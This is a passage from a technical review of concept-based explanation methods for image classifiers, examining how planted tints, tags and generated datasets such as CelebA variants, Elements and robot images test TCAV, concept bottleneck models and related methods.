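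CelebA comes with an identity number for each image (TensorFlow's copy has included it since version 2.1.0), so anyone can check the separation by confirming that the three parts have no identity numbers in common. But the numbers contain mistakes. An earlier clean-up that Wu and colleagues cite reduced the 10,177 identities to 9,996, and they found a few more errors in a sample of 100. A person with two numbers could still be in both training and test. Comparing faces across the parts with a face-recognition network would catch most such cases.

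Reshuffling all the images at random destroys the separation of people between the training and test sets. At the official proportions, if someone has 20 photographs and one is in the test set, another is almost certainly in the training set. About 800 of the 5,068 duplicate pairs would also have one copy in training and the other in test. A network could then recognise the person and recall that this person is blond or young, instead of detecting blond hair or youth. This would inflate its test accuracy. An explanation in terms of hair colour might also be wrong, and the error would not show up in the test results.

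When concepts are planted in CelebA, splitting by person serves the same purpose as keeping all renderings of one digit in the same split. If images of the same woman appear in different splits, a network that has memorised her face may appear to depend less on the planted tint than it does.

### Planting a tint or a rotation in a face

A colour tint can be planted by moving every pixel a fifth of the way towards a chosen colour $c$:

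$$x' = 0.8\,x + 0.2\,c$$

With $c = (255, 0, 0)$ the image becomes redder, and with $c = (0, 0, 255)$ bluer. Both versions go through the same processing, and no value leaves the range from 0 to 255. But a face, unlike a white digit on black, has colours that carry meaning. The pixel values below are made up but plausible:

| | Original | Red tint | Blue tint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | (235, 210, 200) | (239, 168, 160) | (188, 168, 211) |
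| Blond hair | (220, 190, 130) | (227, 152, 104) | (176, 152, 155) |
| Grey hair | (150, 150, 150) | (171, 120, 120) | (120, 120, 171) |

The red tint turns blond hair copper and pale skin pink, which is close to another attribute, "Rosy Cheeks". People usually allow for a tint that covers the whole picture and may still see a blond person, but a network may not. If the task is to detect blond hair, the measured effect of the tint then combines a learned association between red and the class with the effect of hair no longer looking blond.

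A class that doesn't depend on colour is safer. Eyeglasses are a good candidate because their labels are the most consistent. At the rate in the table, the official training set has about 7,600 faces with glasses, enough for the 5,000 per class used in the digit design. One could tint red 90% of the faces with glasses and 10% of those without, and tint the rest blue. Colouring only a narrow border instead would leave hair and skin unchanged, but the planted concept would then be a local mark rather than a property of the face.

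Rotation leaves hair and skin colour unchanged but raises problems with the frame. MMLAB supplies an aligned and cropped version of the photographs, which should have little natural tilt. A half turn of a 178-by-218 image only moves pixels around. A quarter turn requires a square, so 40 rows have to go, and with them some hats or neckties. For an angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees, the largest centred square that still has no empty corners after the rotation has the side

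$$\frac{s}{\cos\theta + \sin\theta}$$

where $s$ is the side of the original square. At 15 degrees, 178 pixels shrink to 145. The upright faces need the same crop, or the network could tell the two groups apart by how much of the head is visible. Because the blur from a 15-degree turn could soften wrinkles and so affect "Young", it is best to turn both groups by the same angle in opposite directions, as with the digits.

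A planted tint has considerable advantages over the supplied attributes. Its label is never wrong, whereas nearly half of the pairs with a pale face have conflicting labels. Because the tint is assigned at random within each class, it is unrelated to age, gender and every other property of the people in that class, labelled or not. CelebA also has no two photographs of the same person that differ only in whether their skin is pale, but each face exists in both tints, so the reference effect can be measured directly.

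### Eight attributes as one class label

Some tests build classes from existing labels instead of editing the photographs. The paper that introduced concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, includes such a task. Each image's class is the binary number formed by its yes-or-no values for the eight attributes whose frequencies are closest to 50%, which gives $2^8 = 256$ classes. The model receives labels for the six most balanced of these attributes as concepts, and the other two are withheld.

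This setup is meant to imitate a realistic situation in which the list of concepts is incomplete. The right answer is also known, because the class depends on exactly eight attributes. Any accuracy that the six concepts can't explain must come from other information in the image.

A 2023 version of the task has 13,507 training images and 3,376 test images of 64 by 64 pixels. These are the results, averaged over five runs. The concept score is the area under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 50%:

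| Model | Class accuracy | Concept score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bottleneck, independent training | 24.3% | 82.9% |
| Bottleneck, sequential training | 24.5% | 82.9% |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 24.2% | 81.1% |
| Concept embedding model | 31.0% | 85.3% |
| Concept embedding model trained with corrections | 38.1% | 88.3% |

The last model is trained with simulated corrections to its concepts, to prepare it for corrections by users. On this task, replacing about a quarter of the concepts with their true labels raised its accuracy by roughly ten points.

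Six yes-or-no concepts have 64 combinations, so a model that used nothing else could predict at most 64 of the 256 classes. A concept embedding has 16 numbers per concept, which is more than enough to encode the withheld attributes too. Tests found more leakage in the last model than in the others, and its developers suggest that leakage may be a healthy by-product of richer concept representations. Leakage may help accuracy, but it makes the explanations less reliable, as it does in jointly trained bottleneck models.

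Going by the frequencies Wu and colleagues found among duplicates, the eight attributes are probably smiling, mouth slightly open, lipstick, high cheekbones, attractive, male, heavy make-up and wavy hair, with the last two withheld. If so, the withheld make-up label can be partly predicted from lipstick and gender, so the concept list is more complete than it looks.

Label noise also limits the scores. If conflicts in the eight labels were independent, two copies of the same photograph would get the same class only about 66% of the time, so the low accuracies are not entirely due to the models. When a user "corrects" a concept in this test, the correction is the supplied label. The class was computed from that label, so the correction helps even if the label is wrong about the face.

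The design supposedly keeps every twelfth image of CelebA's training set, which would give about 13,564 images. But the training and test images add up to 16,883, a twelfth of the whole collection, with 80% used for training. It looks as if all the images were reshuffled. If so, when a test image shows someone with 20 photographs in CelebA, there is about a 73% chance that the training set also contains that person. All the models share this advantage, so their ranking may still hold, but their accuracies could be too high for new faces.

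### Neckties and blond hair

In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) use a correlation that already exists in CelebA, where 99.35% of the blond people wear no necktie. They trained networks to tell blond from non-blond hair and then probed them for "necktie". They reasoned that a network might learn neckties as a sign of non-blond hair, and that a sound method should then give "necktie" a high TCAV score for the non-blond class.

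They drew 200 validation images with a necktie and 200 without, and computed the scores on test images. They repeated this with 30 CAVs per layer and compared two ways of fitting them. A support vector machine (SVM) places the boundary according to the images closest to it. SignalCAV, with yes-or-no labels, amounts to subtracting averages, as in the two-unit example. The scores for non-blond hair in five layers of each network were:

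| Network | SignalCAV | SVM |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 1.000 in every layer | 0.960 to 1.000 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.000 in every layer | 0.452 to 1.000 |
| Inception v3 | 1.000 in every layer | 0.533 to 1.000 |

In three layers, the SVM scores did not differ significantly from 0.5. Aslam and colleagues conclude that SignalCAV finds the right direction and is more stable. The figures clearly show that it is more stable, but the evidence that it finds the right direction is weaker.

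Most people in the photographs wear no necktie, whatever their hair colour, so the 99.35% is less impressive than it sounds. The frequencies in the table of label quality give a correlation of only about −0.14 between neckties and blond hair, compared with 0.8 for colour in the digit design. The networks may not have learned such a weak cue, and nobody measured whether they had.

Gender is a likely alternative explanation. Nearly everyone with a necktie is presumably a man, so the average difference between the two probe groups will include short hair, stubble and the absence of make-up. Blond men are rare in CelebA, with 180 in the test set, so a network that associates men with non-blond hair would give "necktie" a high score even if it ignored neckties. The digit example had the same problem of an unbalanced probe set. Label errors probably make it worse here. If the networks saw crops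 like those in the audit, about 60 of the 200 "necktie" images would show no tie, and the main thing they share with the rest is that they show men in formal clothes.

A probe set of only men, half of them wearing neckties, would remove much of this. Pasting the same tie onto a set of faces and recording how the output changes would be better still, provided some training images also had pasted ties.

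The main proposal in *E-TCAV* concerns speed. In many networks, the last layer before the output is followed only by a weighted sum. The gradient of the class score there is the same for every image, so the sensitivity is

$$S_{C,k} = w_k \cdot v_C$$

where $w_k$ holds the output weights for class $k$. One multiplication replaces a pass through the network for every image. But the TCAV score of a single CAV can then only be 0 or 1, so a score of 1.000 in that layer reveals the sign of one number and nothing about how many faces the concept affects.

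Aslam and colleagues recommend using this layer in place of the few layers before it. They measure agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average absolute difference between their TCAV scores. On CelebA, with SignalCAV, agreement was 1.000 for all five earlier layers in ResNet-50 and Inception v3. In DenseNet-121 it was 0.200 for the nearest layer and between 0.529 and 1.000 for the others. The CelebA tests covered ten combinations of concept and class, eight from a gender classifier with four concepts and two classes, and two for neckties and hair. An agreement of 0.200 would result if the two hair combinations matched perfectly and the eight gender ones did not match at all. The recommendation is therefore risky for DenseNet. Even perfect agreement does not show that a score is correct, because an unbalanced probe set can distort the scores of every layer in the same way.

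### Changing a concept with a generator

Anna Rodum Bjøru and colleagues ask a more concrete question in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, which appeared in December 2025 and as a journal article in February 2026. If a concept had been different, would the classifier have changed its answer? The probability of sufficiency is

$$P\left(\hat{y}_{do(z = z')} = \hat{y}' \mid z,\ \hat{y}\right)$$

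Here $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's actual answer and $z$ is the actual value of the concept. The formula gives the probability that setting the concept to $z'$ would have produced the other answer, $\hat{y}'$. This measure counts only the changes that flip the decision, whereas causal concept effect averages the change in a classifier's output.

The example classifier sorts faces into young and old. An image generator called StarGAN turned the hair grey in 1,505 test faces without grey hair that the classifier had labelled young. When the classifier was run again, its answer changed to "old" with probability 0.318. The explanation for a face in this group is therefore: "The classifier says young, but had the hair been grey, it would have said old with a probability of 32%." The probability was 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women. Adding glasses had almost no effect (0.002).

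Since age influences grey hair and glasses, the framework needs a causal model of the concepts. The researchers used a language model to help choose the direction of each influence, and forced age and gender to be independent although they are correlated in CelebA. The causal modelling affected the estimated effect of make-up on attractiveness. Among young women whom a second classifier rated unattractive, adding make-up changed the rating with probability 0.410 if make-up could also alter the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows, and 0.353 if it could not.

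The same classifier allows a comparison with TCAV. Both measures below refer to faces that it rated unattractive, and a high value means that the change favours "attractive":

| Change | Sufficiency, women | Sufficiency, men | TCAV, women | TCAV, men |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.085 | 0.214 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Remove big nose | 0.574 | 0.147 | 0.745 | 0.714 |
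| Add stubble | 0.139 | 0.117 | 0.256 | 0.251 |

A TCAV score of 0.995 and a sufficiency of 0.034 can both be right, since TCAV also counts effects too small to change the answer. The second row is harder to reconcile, because removing arched eyebrows changed the rating of 21% of the men to "attractive", although according to TCAV their removal should almost always make that rating less likely. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the TCAV direction picks up correlated concepts, which is plausible because arched eyebrows probably go together with make-up in these photographs.

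The problem could also come from the generator. It takes "young" as a yes-or-no value and redraws every face to fit one of the two types. A change meant only for hair colour may therefore also make a nearly old face younger or a very young face older. The explanation then attributes an effect of age to hair colour. Bjøru and colleagues describe this problem and warn that it is worst for misclassified faces near the boundary. They assumed it was negligible in their examples and checked by looking at the images. They also concede that the poorer quality of the grey-haired images may have contributed to the changed answers.

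It is odd that stubble would make 14% of the unattractive women attractive. The generator might have caused this by smoothing their faces or making them look younger. A simple control would be to redraw each face twice, once with the new label and once with all its original labels, and to compare these two images instead of comparing the new one with the photograph. Any age drift common to both would cancel out. MMLab's *CelebA Dialog*, a later set of labels for the same photographs, grades age in several steps and could help train a detector for the remaining drift.

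### Gender without a single direction

The method of Vitry and colleagues, which looks for misleading cues in a network's mistakes, gives less clear results on faces than on coloured digits. They chose training images so that blond hair and gender had a correlation of 0.95, trained ten networks to detect blond hair, and decomposed the activations of image patches into ten concepts per class. If the networks relied on gender, one might have expected a concept to represent it.

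No concept had a correlation above 0.4 with the gender label. The method flagged about three concepts per network, and their correlation averaged 0.16, compared with 0.12 for the other concepts. In the digits, flagged concepts averaged between 0.40 and 0.48 for colour. The "Male" label is among the most reliable in CelebA, so bad labels don't explain the low correlations.

The flagged concepts showed hair, lips, eye make-up, hairlines and dark backgrounds. Each carries some information about gender, but a patch of 50 by 50 pixels rarely shows enough of a face to determine it. Vitry and colleagues conclude that a decomposition into patches cannot represent gender as a single direction. They add that the small number of blond faces may have contributed.

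The network's activations could still contain a single direction for gender. Five concepts that each correlate at 0.3 with gender, but not with each other, would together reach a correlation of $\sqrt{5} \times 0.3 \approx 0.67$, and a CAV fitted to whole faces could combine them. The probe set would need as many blond men as blond women to keep hair colour out of such a vector.

Removing the flagged concepts raised accuracy for the lowest-scoring group, presumably blond men, from 43.4% to 53.8%. That is about 19 more correct classifications among the 180 men in the test set. Overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Removing random concepts gave 45.4% on average, but results varied so much between runs that the comparison is imprecise. Methods that retrain a network using gender labels reach 81% to 89%, so most of the problem remained.

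It is also unclear whether the networks relied on gender or on something correlated with it, such as hair length. The patches for one common concept mostly show long hair. A network that relies on long hair to recognise blond hair would fail on blond men and on blond women with short hair. CelebA has labels for bald, wavy and straight hair but none for hair length, so its attributes can't separate the two explanations. Editing only the hair length in the same photographs could separate them.

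## Tagged photographs and generated images as a check on digit results

A planted colour is easy to find in a digit because the digit sits in the middle of a small black frame and has few other properties that a method could confuse with its colour. Photographs contain backgrounds, objects in any position and dozens of concepts, so a method that recovers colour from digits could still fail on them. Several research groups have therefore planted concepts in larger images, either by adding marks to photographs or by generating whole scenes with a program.

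### Letter tags that compete with the object

In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) used the same three classes as Kim and colleagues' caption experiment but replaced the captions with coloured tags. Zebras got a "Z" in a purple square, taxis a "T" in a magenta square and cucumbers a "C" in a cyan square, each at a random size and position. They tagged 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training photographs and trained a separate network on each version.

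Each network was tested on 200 wrongly tagged photographs per class to find out what it relied on. Taxis carried the "Z", cucumbers the "T" and zebras the "C". If a network predicts "taxi" for a cucumber with a "T", it relies more on the tag than on the cucumber, and if it predicts "cucumber", the reverse is true.

They compared this accuracy with the output of their own method, which estimates how much a concept contributes to a class score:

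1. Subtract the average activations of comparison images from those of concept images, and average the result over all positions. This gives one weight $p_i$ for each channel $i$ of the layer.
2. Use these weights to combine the channels at every position $u$ of a new image. The result is a map $M(u)$, scaled from 0 to 1, of where the concept appears.
3. Raise the activations gradually from zero to their actual values and add up the gradients along the way. This technique, called integrated gradients, gives the contribution $G_i(u)$ of each activation to the class score.
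4. Add up the contributions that belong to the concept:

$$a = \sum_u M(u) \sum_i p_i\, G_i(u)$$

The method keeps only positive weights and contributions, and rescales both. Unlike a TCAV score, the attribution $a$ depends on the size of the contributions as well as their sign. De Santis and colleagues plot the results without listing the values, but the pattern is clear:

| Photographs and wrong tag | Accuracy as more training photographs have tags | Attribution of the object | Attribution of the wrong tag |
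|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumbers with "T" | Falls fastest, mostly to "taxi" | Falls with accuracy | Rises as accuracy falls |
| Zebras with "C" | Falls | Falls with accuracy | Rises as accuracy falls |
| Taxis with "Z" | High up to 75%, low at 100% | Near zero at 100% | Near zero at 100% |

TCAV scores did not follow these changes. They were sensible for the network without tags, but for the other networks they were high for both the objects and the tags, even where accuracy had fallen. Goyal and colleagues likewise found that TCAV gave a score of 1.000 to effects of very different sizes.

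The network did not use the planted "Z". At 100%, the tag identified every zebra in the training set, yet the network predicted "zebra" for any photograph without a "C" or a "T", whether or not it had a "Z". With several classes, a network can treat one class as the default and never learn its cue. The grey nines in the study by Vitry and colleagues may be another example.

The test gave each class only one of the two possible wrong tags. Taxis got the "Z", which the networks largely ignored, so a wrongly tagged taxi was much like an untagged one. Cucumbers got the "T", which was apparently a strong cue. The different rates of decline may therefore be due more to the tags than to the objects. Testing every tag on every class would separate the two effects.

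The positive and negative probe images for the tags also differed in what they showed. The positives were random photographs with the tag, and the negatives were images of cucumbers, taxis and zebras with other tags. A vector for "T" could therefore partly encode the absence of these three objects. Using the same three classes in both sets would remove this difference.

A tag has a known position, so it allows a check that ink colour does not. In the network trained at 100%, De Santis and colleagues measured the overlap between the concept map and the tag on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.43 for "C", 0.45 for "T" and 0.00 for "Z". The maps for "C" and "T" were almost blank on photographs without the tag, so the method did not simply highlight something in every image.

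They also gave explanations of 60 photographs to GPT-5, a multimodal language model, and asked whether the tag or the object mattered more. GPT-5 was right 98.3% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 71.7% with Grad-CAM heat maps and 65.8% with heat maps from integrated gradients. However, the Visual-TCAV explanations included a numerical attribution for each concept, while the other two methods supplied a single heat map, so GPT-5 could often have answered correctly by choosing the larger number. The result is better evidence that the numbers are easy to read than that people would understand the maps.

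### Measured effects in a multimodal model

Accuracy on wrongly tagged photographs shows which cue wins, but not how much each one changes the output. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, measured the changes directly. They trained OpenFlamingo-4B, a model that takes images and text and produces text, to label generated images "positive" or "negative". The images were 224 pixels wide and contained one of eight pairs of features:

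- red or green rectangles
- horizontal or vertical bars
- squares or circles
- one large ellipse or many small ones
- empty or filled ellipses
- striped or solid rectangles
- an ellipse on the left or right
- an ellipse at the top or bottom

Each training set had 400 images, with a correlation of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 between the first feature and the label. At 0.5, the feature should appear in 75% of the positive images and 25% of the negative ones. (One formula in the paper halves the share for negative images, but this conflicts with the proportions given for a later experiment and is probably a mistake.) With ten resampled training sets at each correlation level, the experiment produced 800 measured effects. The 200 test images contained equal numbers of the four combinations of present and absent features, so the difference in average output was not distorted in the way ConExp is.

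Their method, visual concept ranking, needs no labelled concepts. It uses CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches an image, to rate every probe image for each of 10,000 English words. For each word, a linear regression then predicts the ratings from the model's activations, and the regression weights are used as the CAV. A word's importance is the average sensitivity along this vector, so large sensitivities count for more than small ones.

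The correlation between these scores and the measured effects was 0.53 across all eight pairs. It was above 0.6 for six pairs, including the two closest to planted colour and rotation (red/green rectangles and horizontal/vertical bars). The left/right and top/bottom pairs showed no significant positive correlation.

A simpler method did slightly better on this test by correlating CLIP's ratings of the images with the model's outputs, without using the model's internals. As with the colour-coded digits, a method can pass this test without measuring what the network uses.

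To separate the two methods, Janizek and colleagues changed the proportions between training and probing. One feature always matched the label. The other appeared in 10% of the positive and 90% of the negative training images, but in 80% of the positive and 20% of the negative probe images. Visual concept ranking gave the second feature a negative score in 92% of 60 networks, compared with 18% for the simpler method. Janizek and colleagues treated a negative score as correct in every network, but some networks may have ignored the second feature, since the first determined the label by itself. It would have been safer to check the scores against the feature's measured effect in each network.

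The use of regression may partly explain why such an unbalanced probe set did so little harm. In the earlier two-unit example, subtracting averages gave the vector $(1.6, 2)$ for "red", which wrongly included the digit. Regression on the same images gives $(0, 1)$, because the colour unit predicts the colour perfectly and the digit unit adds nothing. Real layers are noisier, so regression will separate concepts less cleanly there, and it cannot separate two concepts that always occur together. Visual-TCAV subtracts averages, so an unbalanced probe set is more likely to distort its concept vectors.

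### Vectors with the wrong name

The expected names were not significant for two of the eight pairs: "empty" and "filled" for the ellipses, and "striped" and "solid" for the rectangles. Because Janizek and colleagues knew what they had planted, they could choose replacements from the highest-ranked words. They used "loops" and "spots" for the ellipses and "bars" and "cube" for the rectangles. Two of the six correlations above 0.6 therefore depend on names they chose after seeing the output.

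A plausible but wrong name is harder to notice with real photographs. When Janizek and colleagues applied the method to images of skin lesions, "tattoo" and "purpura" (purple spots caused by bleeding) appeared to increase the predicted risk of cancer. The images with the highest scores showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark a lesion before a biopsy.

To test this reading, they planted the concept by adding four purple dots to generated images of healthy skin, then measured the change in the model's output. The dots raised the predicted risk on dark skin whether or not the prompt contained example cases, but on light skin only when it contained none. Both results matched the predictions from the ranking. Planting a concept can thus test a name that a method has suggested, as well as the method itself.

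### Position, layers and correlated concepts

MNIST digits are centred, so they are of little use for studying position. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) introduces *Elements*, a generator of artificial images that allows more control. Each image can contain several objects, and each object has seven properties: colour, brightness, size, shape, texture, a shift of the texture, and coordinates. A class such as "contains a striped triangle" requires both properties in the same object, so a network cannot succeed by detecting stripes and a triangle separately.

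Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise striped triangles on the left of an image. They fitted one vector to images with stripes on the left and another to images with stripes on the right. The left-hand vector had high TCAV scores, but the right-hand vector's scores often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors. Both results fit the class definition. A single vector for "stripes" also had a high score, so using it alone would not have shown the difference between left and right.

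In a convolutional layer, one can check whether a concept vector depends on position by grouping its entries by position and computing the length of each group. This would also be useful for planted rotation. An upright 8 is taller than it is wide, and a quarter turn reverses this, so a vector for "rotated" may partly encode ink near the left and right edges.

The choice of layer can also change the result. Let $f$ be the part of the network between two layers, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the vectors for one concept in those layers. The vectors are equivalent if, for every activation $a$,

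$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires $f$ to be linear apart from a component that repeats exactly with period $v_1$. Ordinary networks are very unlikely to have this form, so TCAV scores from different layers measure slightly different things.

For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. The vectors for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer, so poor detection does not explain the contradiction. To see how common such cases are, Nicolson and colleagues computed $|2p - 1|$, where $p$ is the share of layers with a TCAV score above that of random vectors. The average was 0.841 for Elements, equivalent to about 92% of layers agreeing, and 0.868 for a network trained on ImageNet. But 23% of the scores for Elements and 14% of those for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower,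 so at least a quarter of the layers disagreed in those cases. The reference effect can help here because it comes from the network's output and does not depend on the layer examined.

Correlated concepts caused problems similar to those in the digits. Nicolson and colleagues generated three datasets. In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red, though they also came in other colours. In the third, every triangle was red and nothing else was. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first dataset and a small positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost identical.

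Vectors for different colours tended to point in opposite directions, so the vector for "red" also encoded "not blue" and "not green". The digit design has only two colours, and its vector for "red" is exactly the reverse of the one for "green". We therefore cannot determine from those vectors whether a network responds positively to red or negatively to green.

In a dataset where only triangles could be red, TCAV gave "red" a high score for the class "striped triangle", although the label does not depend on colour. The network missed none of the 2,374 test images with a striped triangle, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably did not use red and that the score was misleading. However, perfect accuracy on these images shows only that the network did not need red. It may still have learned to use red, because red was reliable evidence for a triangle. Testing the network on red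 striped squares would settle the question. If it classified them as striped triangles, the high TCAV score would be correct.

### Discovery without concept labels

Unsupervised methods have a harder task, because they must separate the concepts before anyone can name them. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, asked when this is guaranteed to work. They assume that $K$ properties $z$, such as colour and angle, generate each image, and that the network's activations are a linear mixture $e = Dz$ with an invertible matrix $D$. A method recovers the properties if it finds a matrix $M$ for which

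$$Me = PSz$$

where $P$ changes only the order of the properties and $S$ only their scale. They prove that this is possible under four sets of conditions:

| Method | What it searches for | What must be true of the properties |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Uncorrelated, perpendicular directions | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances and perpendicular directions in the network |
| Independent component analysis | Statistically independent directions | Independent, with at most one normally distributed |
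| Disjoint mechanism analysis | Directions that respond to separate pixels | Each changes its own pixels |
| Independent mechanism analysis | Directions that respond to pixels in perpendicular ways | Perpendicular effects on the pixels, with relative sizes that vary between images |

The last two methods, which Leemann and colleagues introduced, work even if the properties are correlated. They also require a network that does not respond to changes unrelated to the $K$ properties.

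A digit whose colour matches its class 90% of the time breaks the conditions for the first two methods. It also breaks the condition for disjoint mechanisms, because colour and shape affect the same pixels. Perpendicular effects are still possible. If $s(u)$ is the grey value at pixel $u$ and $c$ is the ink colour, the pixel's value is $s(u)\,c$. A small change of colour alters it by $s(u)\,c'$, and a small rotation alters it by $s'(u)\,c$. The two effects are perpendicular if the following product is zero:

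$$\left(\sum_u s(u)\,s'(u)\right)(c \cdot c')$$

The sum in brackets is half the change in $\sum_u s(u)^2$. Rotation moves ink without adding or removing any, so this change is zero apart from blur. Colour and rotation therefore meet the condition even though they affect the same pixels. Rotation and slant probably do not, because both push the ends of a stroke sideways. A discovery method might separate colour from rotation but confuse rotation with slanted handwriting. This is a rough guide, since the theorem concerns gradual changes and planted colour usually has just two values.

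Leemann and colleagues confirmed the theory on simple images. Only disjoint mechanism analysis recovered all the properties when three bars changed shade and a fourth moved, and only independent mechanism analysis did when a single bar changed in colour, width and vertical position.

Networks trained on more complex images gave less clear results. Shapes3D contains rendered objects with six properties, including orientation and background colour. Leemann and colleagues correlated two properties at a time and scored from 0 to 1 how well each discovered direction matched exactly one property. Disjoint mechanism analysis had the best score in 11 of 12 tests. Its gain over the networks' own units was 8% to 29% when floor colour was correlated with background colour, but only 2% to 8% when orientation was correlated with background colour, the pair most similar to rotation and colour.

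They also tested a classifier whose label depended on background colour but not on floor colour. Independent component analysis scored 0.652 when the two colours were uncorrelated and 0.311 when they were fairly strongly correlated. Disjoint mechanism analysis did better in the correlated case, but its score of 0.392 was still far from 1. A classifier does not need to encode properties that do not affect the label, so part of this shortfall may come from the network rather than the discovery method. These results make it less surprising that some of the encoded numbers in Xu and colleagues' coloured-digit experiment may have mixed colour with shape.

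### Incomplete lists and failing architectures

In a bottleneck model, the list of concepts is part of the model, so a failure can come from the list or from the architecture. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, separated these causes using generated images of two types of robot, Glorps and Drents. A robot's body parts determine its type by a known rule with a little randomness. Colour doesn't affect the type, and each robot can appear in 71 colour schemes. The images are richer in concepts than MNIST but, at 32 by 32 pixels, hardly more detailed.

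One important concept is whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat. There are ten subtypes of foot, but only six appear in the training images. Skirzyński and colleagues trained four architectures with a list that included "pointy or flat", and again with a list that replaced it with the six known subtypes. An ordinary network reached 88%. The bottleneck models had these accuracies before and after a user corrected all the concepts:

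| Model | "Pointy or flat", before | "Pointy or flat", after | Six subtypes, before | Six subtypes, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard bottleneck | 84.5% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Concept embedding model | 84.2% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 86.8% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 87.3% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 84.3% |

With the six subtypes, no architecture outperformed the ordinary network, even after perfect corrections, because 40% of the test robots have an unfamiliar foot. For these robots, all six concepts are correctly "false", so the model has no way to record that the foot is pointy. After correction, the standard bottleneck got 77% of them right, compared with 92% of the others.

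The three newer architectures can pass extra information from the image to the prediction, so they could in principle have made up for the missing concept. Each failed for its own reason:

- The concept embedding model encoded the shape of unfamiliar feet, but not in the form it had learned to use. A classifier fitted to its embeddings of unfamiliar feet identified their shape with 99% accuracy. One fitted to familiar feet managed only 30% to 90%.
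- The probabilistic bottleneck replaces information from the image with a fixed vector for "present" or "absent" whenever a user corrects a concept. For concepts that it could not detect, the two vectors were nearly identical, so a correction removed information and added almost none.
- The energy-based bottleneck uses the same encoding for concepts and labels. Learning the incomplete concepts made this encoding worse, and accuracy before corrections rose by 8 points when Skirzyński and colleagues left the concepts out of training.

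The robot results suggest a limit to the advantage that concept embedding models had on the CelebA task. The withheld CelebA attributes looked much the same in training and testing, but the robots' feet took new forms in testing.

The robots also provide direct evidence of leakage. In one experiment, where CLIP supplied the concept labels, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each predicted concept value with the model's own yes-or-no answer, so 0.97 became 1 but the concept still counted as present. Accuracy fell by about as much as it did when they inserted the true labels, so the models had relied on the exact values. A digit model whose value for "red" also encodes shape would fail in the same way.

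How much corrections helped depended on which concepts they fixed. A simulated expert and a language model each averaged about 80% accuracy across concepts, but the expert's corrections recovered 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's recovered only 11%. The language model made most of its errors on knees, which the bottleneck could not detect at this resolution and which needed correction most often.

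A second generator tests the effect of more concepts, using images of completed Sudoku boards. The model has to check 27 conditions, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all of them hold. If each check has an independent error rate of 1%, the model makes at least one error on about 24% of boards. At 2.5%, it does so on about half. When Skirzyński and colleagues reduced the resolution from 50 to 10 pixels per cell, each check became only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with an error rose from a quarter to more than half. The same drop in accuracy would be barely noticeable in a digit model with two planted concepts.

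### Correct rules for an inaccurate classifier

Generated images can also make an explanation look better than it is. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) explains a classification by choosing from a list of logical rules. Its generated dataset uses 16 visual patterns with invented names on a tiled background, and six rules define three classes. One rule for the class "Kallow" requires Alorn or Vornex, requires Krad or Zandool, and excludes four other patterns. Four of the 16 patterns appear in no rule, so they could be used to test for false alarms.

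Their method, FLUENT, combines the classifier's answer with the outputs of 16 concept detectors and weights each by its measured error rate. This requires more separate sets of images than the digit design:

| Set | Images | Purpose |
|---|---:|---|
| Label training | 15,000 | Train the classifier |
| Label test | 3,000 | Measure the classifier's error rates |
| Concept training | 16,000 | Train the concept detectors |
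| Concept test | 3,200 | Measure the detectors' error rates |
| Explanation test | 300 | Check the selected rules |

For the digits, this would mean fitting the CAV on one part of the probe set and measuring its accuracy on the other. The test images would then not be used to build the explanation.

Mirhaji and colleagues tested 12 pretrained networks, and the best one led to the correct rule for 96.7% of the images. Two versions of another network each classified more than 94% of the images correctly, but one led to the correct rule in 93.7% of cases and the other in only 54.0%. Each class has two rules, so 54.0% is about what one would get by recognising the class and guessing the rule. The detectors built on the second version averaged only 56.9% accuracy, so high classification accuracy did not mean that a simple detector could identify the concepts from the network's features.

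The ResNet-50 classifier was right on 39.0% of the images, yet the selected rules implied the correct class for 85.3%, so those rules cannot accurately describe how the classifier reached its answers. Mirhaji and colleagues say that FLUENT interprets the image in expert terms and does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning. They measure rule accuracy against ground truth about the data, one of the two kinds that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish. Testing whether the rules agree with the model would require adding or removing a pattern and recording the change in the classifier's output. The backgrounds would need the same test, because the dataset does not rule them out as a cue.

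FLUENT's second dataset, photographs of bees, does not separate its image sets as the first does. All 600 images for testing explanations are also among the 8,125 used to measure the classifier's error rates. Even with this advantage, the selected rules gave the correct class less often than the classifier did for all 12 networks, in one case 85.8% of the time compared with 99.7%. Mirhaji and colleagues point out that detectors that work on selected examples may fail on field photographs, where the relevant body part may be hidden or seen from an unusual angle.

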